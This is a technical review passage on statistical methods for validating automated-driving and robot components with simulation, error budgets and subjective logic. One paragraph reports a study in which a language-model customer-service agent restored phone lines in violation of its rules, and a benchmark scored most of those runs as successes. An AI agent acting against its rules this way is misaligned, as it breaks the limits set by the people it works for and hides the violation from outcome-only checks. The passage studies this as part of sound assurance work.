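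The theorem gives nearly the same answer. With $k/(k+n)=781/919$ and $\rho^2=0.99$, the variance should fall by 84.1%, making the estimate from 138 real events as precise as one from 870. The reported figure uses variances estimated separately on the two samples, so a small difference is expected. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85.0%, because the combined estimate can be no more precise than one from 138 + 781 = 919 real events.

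The other three reductions were between 69.5% and 81.7%. One row of the published results is inconsistent. For distance from the lane centre on curved roads, the stated reduction is 74.3%, but the printed variances imply about 92%. The theoretical maximum is 84.9%, so the error is probably in a printed variance.

These conditions are very favourable because each simulation starts from a recording of the real event it is meant to predict, and because every event contributes to an average distance, whereas only failures provide much information about a failure rate. Each of the 781 extra simulations also required a recording of a real scene, although the recording did not have to be made with the current software.

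A simulator that predicts real results poorly may still be useful if its output is corrected. Luo and colleagues train a small neural network, the metric correlator, to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. They tested it on a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded velocity, using 200 pairs of real and simulated runs and 400 more simulated runs. The raw simulated results had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real ones. After the correlator was trained on 50 of the pairs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real results in the remaining pairs.

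The variance still fell by only 6%, because the 50 training pairs could not be used again in the estimate. Luo and colleagues say that matching this without simulation would have required 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to about 6% more tests. The 38% comes from comparing 200 real tests with the 145 pairs that the formula requires at a correlation of 0.62. That comparison leaves out the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195. Their published condition for when a correlator is worthwhile also ignores this loss of paired tests and compares only the two reduction factors.

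### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea reached machine learning under another name. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a scientist with a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions from a model. They average the predictions over the large set and then add the average error found on the measured cases, which they call the rectifier:

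$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f(X_i)\right)$$

With real results as $Y$ and simulated results as $f$, this is the control-variate estimator with $\beta=1$, which survey statisticians have long known as the difference estimator. With the weight fixed at 1, adding simulations makes the estimate worse if the difference between real and simulated results varies more than the real results do. To avoid this, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses the weight from the data, and its best weight for an average equals the $\beta$ given earlier. Prediction-powered inference is the more general framework because it also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

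Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that when real and predicted results are both pass or fail, no estimator that is unbiased in large samples can go below the $1-\rho^2$ floor, and that the tuned weight reaches it. For a more precise estimate, engineers need a better predictor or more real tests.

Engineers have to estimate the tuned weight from a finite sample, and errors in it add variance to the combined estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only as the number of real measurements grows without limit. For normally distributed results, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.071 for 200 pairs. The robot's raw correlation was 0.073,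 so the method was barely worth using.

Estimating the weight on the same pairs used for the correction also makes the result look more precise than it is. The calculated interval is then always narrower than the one from real data alone, even when the true error is larger. On protein data with only 20 measured cases, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value just 87% of the time, although the correlation was 0.81.

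The remedy is cross-fitting, in which engineers split the pairs into groups, fit the weight or the correlator on all groups but one, apply it to the group left out, and repeat until every group has been left out once. Every pair is then used for both fitting and estimation, but the weight or correlator applied to a pair is never fitted on that pair. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses this scheme to train the predictor itself, and in its experiments the resulting intervals were narrower than those from setting half the data aside for training.

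### Sixty objects and a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested how much prediction-powered inference reduces the real-world testing needed when the confidence interval must be valid for any sample size. They applied their version, SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up toy food and kitchen items. They photographed about 120 objects, generated a three-dimensional model of each, and scored every attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). For each analysis, they drew 60 pairs of real and simulated results at random, added hundreds or thousands of further simulated results, and calculated a 90% confidence interval.

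| Control software | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| The same, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first row, the variance of the difference is about half that of the real scores, which would suggest a saving of nearly half. The actual saving was smaller, probably because an interval calculated without assuming a particular distribution has to allow for the wide range of values the combined data could take.

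The third row is the most relevant to safety. From the easier positions, the robot almost always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.98. The few imperfect results had no visible connection with the imperfect results in the simulator, and correcting for the simulator only added noise.

Badithela and colleagues also tested the control-variate intervals from Sim2Val on artificial data with a known average. With 100 pairs and a very high correlation, the intervals contained the true value less often than claimed, and the shortfall grew with the number of simulations. The calculation treats the variance estimated from a small paired sample as exact. It also uses Chebyshev's inequality, a very general bound that gives wide intervals when the required confidence is high. At 99.99% confidence, the interval extends 100 standard errors to each side, compared with 3.9 under a normal distribution.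 Luo and colleagues also allow intervals based on the normal distribution, but these are unreliable for small samples and rare events.

SureSim's weak point is the source of its extra simulations. No large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took the additional objects from a different repository and removed types without a real counterpart. In the second experiment, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The estimator lowers the real average from 0.825 to about 0.78 on the assumption that the paired objects were unusually easy. If the scores differ because the repository contains a different kind of object, that correction is a mistake, and the confidence interval does not account for this possibility.

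The same would happen in a driving test if the real scenes came from ordinary traffic and the extra simulations from a library of difficult cases. Engineers have to draw all the scenes in the estimate from the operational profile or reweight them to match it. Simulated scenes added to fill gaps in coverage therefore belong in a separate test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a newer evaluation framework for robot arms, uses the paired protocol and draws the real and simulated environments from one distribution, as the theory requires.

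### When no pairs exist

Paired real and simulated results are often unavailable, because the real data may come from an earlier version of the software or nobody may have measured the exact positions of the objects. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) separate the data used to learn from the data used to estimate. A neural network learns to predict the real result from a description of the scene, and it can train on data from simulations, older software versions or other countries. The estimate uses only scenes from the intended conditions. A small set has real results, which supply the correction through cross-fitting, and a larger set has only descriptions. Poor training data can make the predictor less useful, but can't bias the estimate.

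The first of three studies assessed how a motion planner trained on US recordings would perform in Germany. It measured the distance between the planner's planned position after three seconds and the recorded car's actual position. Using US results as training data, along with 86,848 German scenes without results, reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%, equivalent to running 18% to 25% more German tests. The second study used 5,000 results from five earlier versions of a planner to help assess the sixth, which had 200 results. The variance fell by 38.4%, equivalent to having about 325 results instead of 200. This study used full simulation in place of real driving, so it does not show how well the method would predict results on a road.

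The third study did use a real robot, which had to stack one block on another. The researchers ran 100 real attempts and 5,000 simulated ones with separately trained control software, and photographed 200 further starting positions without running the robot. The combined estimate had a lower variance than an estimate from the real attempts alone, and the variance tended to fall further when they split the data into more groups.

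A fixed weight can make the estimate less precise than using the real results alone. In an additional experiment, Luo and colleagues used a conventionally trained predictor in the second study, which had only 257 scenes without results. Compared with using the real results alone, the variance was 2.8 times as large with a weight of 1 and 34% smaller with a tuned weight. The average prediction over 257 scenes was very uncertain, and a weight of 1 passed all of that uncertainty on to the estimate. In the German study, which had over 86,000 scenes without results, tuning the weight made a difference of only about three percentage points.

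### Rare failures

All these experiments estimate averages of quantities that vary from test to test, but a safety target usually concerns a rare event. If the true failure rate is 0.002, then 200 real tests will contain 0.4 failures on average, with a 67% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the measured covariance and the tuned weight are both zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. The exact binomial bound for 200 tests without a failure is 1.5%, more than seven times the true rate, and the 10,000 simulations do not lower it.

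Adding simulated results to 200 real tests does not satisfy the zero-failure rule, which requires about 1,500 real tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.002. If the correlation between real and simulated results is known to be 0.95, the combined data can estimate an average with the same variance as 1,736 real tests, but the system has still had only 200 real opportunities to fail. Establishing that correlation also requires real failures to compare with simulated ones, and collecting even 30 would take about 15,000 real tests at a failure rate of 0.002.

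High correlations are also much harder to achieve when failures are rare. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the correlation in terms of the failure rate and the predictor's accuracy. Consider a simulator that reproduces 90% of real failures and 99% of real passes. If the system fails 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.89 and simulation can replace up to 80% of the real tests. If it fails 0.2% of the time, the correlation is 0.37 and simulation can replace at most 14%, because the simulator's false alarms outnumber the real failures it reproduces by more than five to one.

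Engineers could aim their real tests at the scenes that the simulator flags. In 10,000 scenes, this simulator would flag about 118, of which 18 would be real failures, and it would miss about two more. Repeating all 118 in reality would reveal the 18 failures, whereas 200 random tests would find 0.4 on average. But only 82 of the 200 real tests would then remain for the 9,882 scenes that passed in simulation, and even if all 82 passed, up to 3.6% of those scenes could still fail in reality. That upper bound is weaker than the one 200 random tests would support.

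Researchers have also tried other ways to cope with scarce real data. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, design control variates specifically for crash rates, using only the few variables that make a traffic scene critical. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that methods based on correcting the simulator gain too little from abundant simulation. They use a collection of simulators, even inaccurate ones, to decide how much weight each real result should get, without correcting the simulators' errors. In a test with a real robot arm, most of their collections estimated its average placement error better than a plain average of the same trials did, but a collection skewed to one side did not. The approach is limited for rare failures, because if 200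 real tests all pass, any weighted average of the results gives an estimated failure rate of zero.

A continuous measure, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, gets more information from each test because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. The average distance is still the wrong thing to estimate, because two cars can have the same average while one comes dangerously close far more often. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the method to measures of extreme outcomes. Prediction-powered inference can already estimate quantiles by comparing how often real and simulated results fall below each candidate distance. But 200 real tests will usually include none of the closest 0.2% of encounters, which leaves no real results to compare.

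## How are the separate uncertainties added up against a safety target?

Sampling error, wrong labels and biased data each have their own correction, but a safety target is a single number, so engineers have to combine the corrections before they can tell whether a component meets it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to do this for a stop-sign detector in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They object that safety arguments usually quantify only the test result and describe everything else in words. This can make a component look safer than it is, because wrong labels and use outside the operating domain add failures that the test does not count. It can also rule out a usable component, because a monitor in the car may catch some of its errors.

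In the paper's example, a safety-related failure means missing a stop sign with no warning that the output may be wrong. The safety target allows this for at most 1 sign in 500 (0.002), with 99.99% confidence.

### The stop-sign budget

The operating domain is public streets in Germany, and the test consists of 100,000 images of stop signs on those streets. A detector at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, so at this confidence a detector passes only if it misses fewer than 149. To have an even chance of passing, it needs a true miss rate of about 0.0015.

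The car may also leave its operating domain, for example by crossing into France or by meeting German signs with a new design. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. If $p_T$ is the upper confidence bound from the test and $p_O$ the share of use outside the domain, the failure probability is

$$p\le p_T(1-p_O)+p_O$$

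They would estimate $p_O$ from records of where the fleet has driven, how often traffic signs have changed, and expert judgement. $p_O$ grows with time since the test, so the safety argument eventually no longer holds. At the time they consider, $p_O$ is 0.0005, which leaves about 0.0015 for the test.

A monitor in the car can partly restore the permitted test failure rate. When it flags a doubtful output, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over. If the monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, its detection rate $d_F$ is at least 30% at 99.99% confidence, and the permitted rate rises to about 0.0021. The car can also use GPS to detect that it has left Germany. If foreign trips make up half of all use outside the domain and GPS detects 99% of them, the share of that use detected, $d_O$, is 49.5%. The permitted rate then rises to about 0.0025.

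The last term covers wrong labels. With a label-fault rate $p_L$, the complete budget is

$$p\le (p_T+p_L)(1-p_O-d_F)+p_O(1-d_O)$$

The table shows how much each step leaves for the test, first with perfect labels and then with a label-fault rate of 0.001.

| Included in the budget | Permitted test bound | Misses allowed | Permitted bound with label faults | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
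| Test only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| And use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| And detection of failures | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| And detection of use outside the domain | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

Kläs and colleagues give miss counts only for the test-only case, as fewer than 149 and fewer than 64. The other counts follow from the exact binomial bound, which allows at most 149 and 64 misses in the test-only case.

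### Why label faults use up the budget

A real failure either appears in the test record or escapes it because the label is wrong. Failures of the second kind cannot be more common than label faults, so

$$p=P(\text{failure, recorded})+P(\text{failure, not recorded})\le p_{\text{measured}}+p_{\text{label}}$$

The true rate reaches this limit only if every label fault hides a failure. If the detector failed on mislabelled signs no more often than on others, a label-fault rate of 0.001 would add only about 0.001 × 0.002, or 2 in a million, which is 500 times less than the 0.001 added at the limit. Kläs and colleagues reject that assumption because signs that are hard to label also tend to be hard to detect.

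The same sum applies wherever a scoring rule can pass a bad result. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. In 30 of them, the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, which the rules forbid. The benchmark scored 22 of these runs as successes because it checked only the outcome. A bound on the recorded failure rate therefore does not cover such violations without another bound on the share that the benchmark passes.

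Once the label-fault rate reaches 0.002, label faults use up the whole target and no test result can meet it. With 100,000 images the limit is slightly lower, about 0.0019, because even a test with no misses leaves an upper bound of 0.00009 on the miss rate. When annotators carefully relabelled KITTI and Cityscapes, the new labels still omitted 11.6% and 3.8% of the objects, respectively. Stop signs are easier to label than distant pedestrians, but their fault rate would have to be dozens of times lower than in these data sets to meet the target.

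To make a test possible again, engineers have to replace the assumption that every label fault hides a failure. They can measure the share $h$ that does:

$$p\le p_{\text{measured}}+h\,p_{\text{label}}$$

Suppose experts correct 300 randomly chosen label faults and the detector fails on 30 of them. At 99.99% confidence, $h$ is then at most about 18%. A label-fault rate of 0.005, which would have made the test impossible, now takes up only 0.0009 of the target. The faults must be chosen at random, because a search that starts from the detector's detections finds mostly faults that hide no failure.

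The label-fault rate also has to be measured over the images that contain a real stop sign. The test uses only images labelled as containing a stop sign, so it leaves out any real sign that the annotator overlooked. The share of real stop signs without a label can be much larger than the share of wrong labels in the whole collection. Suppose a collection of 10 million images has 100,000 correctly labelled stop signs and a label-fault rate of 0.1%. If all 10,000 faults are overlooked stop signs, 9% of the real signs are missing from the test.

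### How much credit a monitor deserves

The published formula for run-time detection uses the factor $1-p_O-d_F$, which is an approximation. The monitor's credit should apply only to failures inside the operating domain, so the exact factor is $(1-p_O)(1-d_F)$. The published version subtracts too much, but the difference is about 3 in 10 million and changes none of the rounded results.

A more serious problem is that the monitor's detection rate is estimated from the detector's misses, and a better detector produces fewer of them. Kläs and colleagues calculate the rate from about 200 misses, but a detector with 200 misses in the test would exceed even the most generous allowance in the table, which is 192. If the detector missed only ten signs and the monitor flagged four of them, the lower bound on the detection rate would be just under 3%.

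Engineers can avoid this by counting only the misses that the monitor failed to flag, which are the safety-related failures. With 85 of 200 misses flagged, 115 remain. If the labels are correct, the budget with GPS allows 127 unflagged misses, so the detector passes. Using separate bounds rejects it on the same data because that method assumes both an unluckily low number of misses and an unluckily high number of flags. The direct count needs only one confidence bound and no approximation.

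The complete formula multiplies $p_L$ by the same factor as $p_T$, which assumes that the monitor catches misses hidden by label faults as often as it catches recorded ones. No evidence supports this, because engineers measured the monitor only on recorded misses. If it catches none of the hidden misses, the permitted test bound in the last row of the table drops from 0.0015 to about 0.0011, and the number of misses allowed drops from 106 to 70.

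Even an accurately measured detection rate does not show that a monitor is useful. A monitor that flags every output catches all failures, but the car would slow down or call the driver at every junction. Engineers therefore also have to set a limit on false alarms, and they need evidence that the car's reaction to a warning is safe.

For use outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues give credit only to simple checks such as GPS. Statistical detectors compare new images with the training data, but measuring their detection rate would require a representative sample of everything outside the domain, which nobody has. Fraunhofer IESE, where the team works, later published such a detector in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*. It gave ten batches of German traffic signs uncertainty scores between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of photographed house numbers scores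 between 0.88 and 1. The scores were closer together for two collections of photographs used for detecting people, at up to 0.15 for the familiar collection and about 0.45 for the unfamiliar one. The score can therefore separate data sets that the researchers chose, but these results do not provide a value for $d_O$, because the unfamiliar scenes that a car meets may resemble the training data much more closely than house numbers do.

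### Five bounds at 99.99%

Kläs and colleagues state the final result at the same 99.99% confidence as each of its parts. The complete budget contains five uncertain numbers: the test failure rate, the share of use outside the domain, the two detection rates and the label-fault rate. If each bound has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.05%, so the bounds together support only 99.95% confidence in the total.

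Huang proves the general rule that the bounds on separate failures add up, and so do the chances that each bound is wrong. This rule, called a union bound, holds however the errors are related. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses it for a table of perception error rates and notes that assuming independence would give a tighter result. With five bounds at 99.99%, the improvement would be tiny, since the union bound and 0.9999⁵ both give about 99.95%.

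To restore 99.99% confidence overall, engineers can calculate each bound at 99.998%. This tightens the test requirement only slightly. The test-only allowance falls from 149 misses to 144, and the allowance for the complete budget with label faults falls from 106 to about 101 if the other terms stay the same. Meeting the stricter level is much harder for the other terms. At 99.99%, showing that the label-fault rate is below 0.001 already requires about 9,200 carefully checked signs with no faults, and at 99.998% it requires about 10,800.

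The remaining doubt matters if it concerns a component that could fail very often. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who believes, with a doubt of $x$, that the failure probability is at most $y$. In the worst case the probability is exactly $y$ if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next use fails is then

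$$x+y-xy$$

With $y=0.002$, a doubt of 0.01% raises the figure to 0.0021, a doubt of 0.05% to 0.0025, and a doubt of 1% to 0.012, six times the target. The calculation shows why a strict limit is of little use with ordinary 99% confidence, although a test's confidence level is not automatically an expert's degree of belief.

Bishop and colleagues consider this result too pessimistic to be useful on its own, but a little successful operation improves it greatly. If the claimed probability of failure is 0.0005, with 1% doubt about the claim, 50 uses without failure reduce the worst-case probability from 0.0105 to 0.00057, because a component that nearly always fails would have failed by then. This works only if the uses represent real operation and someone recognises every failure, and longer testing does not remove doubts about either condition.

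Expert estimates are the weakest part of the joint confidence. A bound of 0.0005 on use outside the domain at 99.99% confidence means that the experts would be wrong in one such estimate in 10,000. Nobody has a long enough record of expert estimates to check this, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts judge the extreme tails of distributions very poorly. The result is also sensitive to the estimate. If the true share were 0.001, the allowance without run-time detection would fall from 106 misses to 64. The experts must estimate the share of stop signs that the car meets outside the domain, but fleet records usually show time or distance. If foreign roads have twice as many stop signs per kilometre as domestic ones, the share of kilometres driven abroad will be only about half the share of stop signs met there, which is the figure the budget needs.

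### Terms that depend on one another

Adding failure rates is safe even when the failures overlap. If some misses occur on images that are both mislabelled and outside the domain, the sum counts them twice and overestimates the total failure rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states that the total risk from several causes lies between the largest single risk and the sum, and that the sum is the safe figure when the overlap is unknown.

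Unlike adding, multiplying two safeguards' failure probabilities can greatly understate the risk, because the probability that both fail can be as high as the smaller of the two. In the stop-sign budget, the credit for the monitor is legitimate because engineers tested the monitor on the detector's own misses. If they had tested it on another detector's errors, it might still overlook the faded signs that this detector misses.

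The combined failure probability can depend heavily on whether sensors fail independently. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If misses are independent, the car fails to brake with a probability of 1.1×10⁻⁵, and engineers would need about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate by testing the car as a whole. But if the third sensor fails whenever either of the others does, the probability can be as high as 3/1002, or about 0.003, roughly 270 times higher. The framework assumes independence here because a camera, a LiDAR and a radar work in different ways, and it calls this a first analysis.

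### Bias and coverage in the budget

Kläs and colleagues leave the uncertainties from biased and incomplete test data for later work, but either can outweigh the ones they include. For example, the detector that failed ten times as often at night as by day would miss an average of 145 in 100,000 mostly daytime images, which is few enough to pass. Its failure rate in use, however, was 0.0037, nearly twice the target. The uncertainty budget should therefore use the reweighted result, with its wider confidence bound.

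If engineers chose the test images by hand, the sum needs a separate term for untested conditions inside the operating domain. Suppose they label 5,000 random road scenes and find no condition that is missing from the test. At 99.99% confidence, missing conditions could still make up 0.18% of use, which is almost the whole 0.2% target. To limit this term to 0.02%, they would need to label about 46,000 such scenes. A test set drawn at random from operation does not need this term.

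### Worst-case addition or a full probability model

The stop-sign budget sets every uncertain number to its least favourable value at once. A full probability model instead gives each number a distribution and calculates the distribution of the total. Suppose three terms have best estimates of 0.0008, 0.0003 and 0.0002, each with a standard error of 0.0001. The total estimate is 0.0013. Adding the three 99.99% upper bounds gives 0.0024, which exceeds the target of 0.002. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of the total is 0.00017 and its 99.99% upper bound is 0.0019, which meets the target. But the decision depends on the correlation between the errors, which few projects could measure. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair is enough to push the bound slightly above 0.002.

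The uncertainties are likely to be correlated when several terms come from the same data. Dong and colleagues assume that the estimates for all their small cells are independent, although neighbouring cells get their probabilities from the same recorded points. Herd and colleagues combined evidence from separate driving conditions and got the same average recall as from the pooled count, 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. A pooled count of only about 1,150 labelled people would be as uncertain, and they had 24,650. If the test images were a random sample of future driving, the pooled count would already allow for rare conditions, so some of the extra uncertainty comes from the rule for combining the evidence.

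Worst-case addition is preferable when there are few terms, nobody knows how they are related, and the total still fits the target. A reviewer can check the sum by hand and see which term makes up most of it. The main weakness of this method is that adding several worst cases can make the target impossible to meet, as label faults do in the stop-sign example.

A full model is worth the effort when safety depends on redundancy, because a simple sum ignores the protection that a second sensor adds. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW used a full model to develop and gain approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers estimated distributions from experiments, field data and expert knowledge, simulated many hazardous situations, and examined which uncertainties affected the risk most. Herd and colleagues doubt that a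 single model of all dependencies is usually feasible for a whole vehicle. They note that safety cases in industry combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. Engineers can also combine distributions for the quantities they have measured with worst-case values for the others.

If the uncertainties still add up to more than the safety target allows, engineers can move part of the target to another component. Bishop and colleagues describe this happening at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Extensive testing later confirmed with high confidence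 that the software met this weaker target.

### Later work on the method

Kläs and colleagues planned to try the budget on several real applications, and the group's later work developed individual parts of it. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues built a software tool for documenting evidence about test data and demonstrated it on traffic-sign images. The tool automatically finds suspicious labels, which people then check and correct. The resulting claim is that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a safety-engineering principle under which risk is reduced until further improvement would not be worth its cost. In the demonstration, they did not add a rate of remaining label faults to the budget.

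The original argument contains both kinds of claim, and this work covers the other kind. However, Kläs and colleagues had warned that reasonable effort is usually not enough to make label faults negligible. A team that follows the 2023 procedure would therefore still have to estimate how many faults remain after the corrections, and how many of those hide failures, before it could compare the test result with a numerical target.

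## How is confidence in the evidence itself expressed?

A safety budget adds up failure rates, but some doubts about the evidence have no measurable rate. The result of a test on 480 road signs has a sampling distribution, which describes how much the result would vary if engineers drew another 480 signs at random. The completeness of a list of driving conditions has no such distribution, because the team wrote a single list and did not draw it at random from a population of lists. Sampling more scenes can reveal new combinations of the attributes on the list, but not an attribute that nobody thought to record.

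Engineers can still be more or less confident that the list is complete. A single probability expresses this confidence poorly, because 50% could mean that a component passed 500 of 1,000 tests or that nobody knows anything about it. Subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang, distinguishes these two cases.

### Opinions and discounting

An opinion about a claim consists of a belief $b$ that the claim is true, a disbelief $d$ that it is false, an uncertainty $u$ for whatever the evidence leaves open, and a base rate $a$, which is the probability that someone would assign without any evidence. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one, and the overall probability of the claim is $b+a\,u$. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the opinion is

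$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The prior weight $W$, usually 2, determines how quickly uncertainty falls as results accumulate. Every such opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution for the success rate, with parameters $r+aW$ and $s+(1-a)W$. If the base rate is 0.5, a weight of 2 gives the uniform prior and a weight of 1 gives the Jeffreys prior. For plain test counts, an opinion is therefore the ordinary Bayesian result in another notation. Inverting the formula for $u$ converts any opinion into an equivalent number of tests, $W/u-W$.

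What subjective logic adds is a set of rules for combining opinions. One of them, discounting, was designed for second-hand information, such as a friend's recommendation of a mechanic. If $(b_B,d_B,u_B)$ is an opinion about how trustworthy the source is, the source's own opinion $(b,d,u)$ becomes

$$b'=b_B\,b,\qquad d'=b_B\,d,\qquad u'=d_B+u_B+b_B\,u$$

Distrust of the source increases uncertainty instead of disbelief, because an unreliable recommendation is no evidence that the mechanic is bad.

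### A traffic-sign test, discounted twice

Herd and Burton applied discounting to test results. They trained a network on a public collection of German traffic signs, for a highway pilot that must return control to the driver at construction sites. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. With $r=470$ and $s=10$, the opinion is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Herd and Burton give a 95% interval of 0.956 to 0.991 for the recall and suggest using the lower end as a cautious estimate. However, the central 95% of the corresponding Beta distribution runs from about 0.962 to 0.989, and the published limits match a 99% interval.

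They then discounted this opinion for the calibration of the network's confidence scores. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For the 480 construction signs, the squared differences add up to 2.148. Dividing by 482 gives a disbelief of 0.004, and the stated formula for uncertainty gives 2/482, also about 0.004. The published opinion is (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002). Its uncertainty fits 2/12,631, so the calculation seems to have used all 12,629 test images for the uncertainty but only the construction signs for the disbelief. Using the construction signs for both gives (0.991, 0.004, 0.004), which noticeably changes the discounted result.

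| Opinion about recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test count alone | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 480 | 0.962–0.989 |
| Discounted, published calibration | 0.971 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 227 | 0.951–0.991 |
| Discounted, recalculated calibration | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 155 | 0.943–0.992 |
| Also discounted for 90% coverage | 0.870 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 16 | 0.77–1.00 |

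Bad calibration probably should not reduce confidence in the recall. Herd and Burton argue that it may cause misclassifications and so bias the recall, but any such misclassifications are already counted among the ten misses, so the network has still found 470 of the 480 signs. Calibration matters if the car uses the scores, for example to decide when to warn the driver, but that is a separate claim.

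### What 90% coverage costs

Herd and Burton tried a range of values for coverage of the listed combinations of conditions instead of measuring it. The lower end of their interval fell from 0.94 at nearly complete coverage to 0.91 at 99% and 0.70 at 90%.

The last row of the table shows why the drop is so steep. Discounting by 90% coverage leaves an uncertainty of at least 0.1, which is equivalent to 18 tests. After the calibration discount, the 480 images count for about 16 tests, and even 480 million images would count for no more than 18. The discount affects a strict target even more. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts as failure, so a coverage gap of only 0.4% would use up the whole stop-sign target of 0.002.

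This loss is hard to justify as a statement about recall. Missing combinations do not make the results for the tested ones less certain, and their effect on overall recall depends on how often they occur and how well the network does in them. With a coverage of 90%, they could make up 10% of all encounters with construction signs, or half. If they make up 10% and the network misses every sign in them, the overall recall is still at least 0.9 × 0.962, or about 0.87, where 0.962 is the low end of the interval for the tested conditions. The discounted opinion extends down to 0.77, which would require failures that the test has practically ruled out. If they make up half, the recall could be as low as 0.48, and the discounted opinion is far too optimistic.

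Discounting also penalises thoroughness. A team that checks ten properties of its data and finds each of them 99% satisfactory multiplies its belief by 0.99 ten times, which leaves about 90%, while a team that checks nothing keeps the full 480 images. To avoid this, a reviewer would have to fix the list of properties in advance and treat every unchecked one as unknown, but a single unknown property reduces the belief to zero.

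Herd and Burton present their work as preliminary. They note that the resulting distributions quantify subjective trust and still need to be tested for how well they capture actual statistical uncertainty.

### Separate opinions for separate conditions

*CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues' 2026 study of a driving-image detector, handles conditions more defensibly. It keeps a separate opinion for each combination of weather and time of day, and an opinion about how often each combination occurs, rather than discounting one overall result. A rule called deduction then merges the separate opinions into one, weighting each by how often its combination occurs.

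The separate opinions show where evidence is thin. For all labelled people together, recall is 0.653 and uncertainty is 0.0001. For fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 of 22 people, the opinion is (0.208, 0.708, 0.083). Rain at night, with 218 people found and 157 missed, has an expected recall of 0.58 and an uncertainty of 0.005. Engineers therefore know that the detector is weak in rain at night and needs improvement, but for fog they also need more data before they can say how weak it is.

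The merged opinion is about 21 times as uncertain as the pooled count, which Herd and colleagues attribute to sparse conditions and to uncertainty about how common each condition is. Much of it probably comes from the prior weight. Each condition has its own opinion and so its own weight of 2. If condition $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $n$ labelled people and there are $k$ conditions, the average uncertainty is

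$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{n_i+2}\;\approx\;\frac{2k}{n}$$

provided that most conditions contain many people. The pooled uncertainty is about $2/n$, so keeping conditions apart multiplies it by roughly the number of conditions. The published factors, from 15 for bicycles to 25 for cars, are about what one would expect from this alone. The same increase would appear if the detector were equally good in all weather, so it is not a measure of how uneven the performance is.

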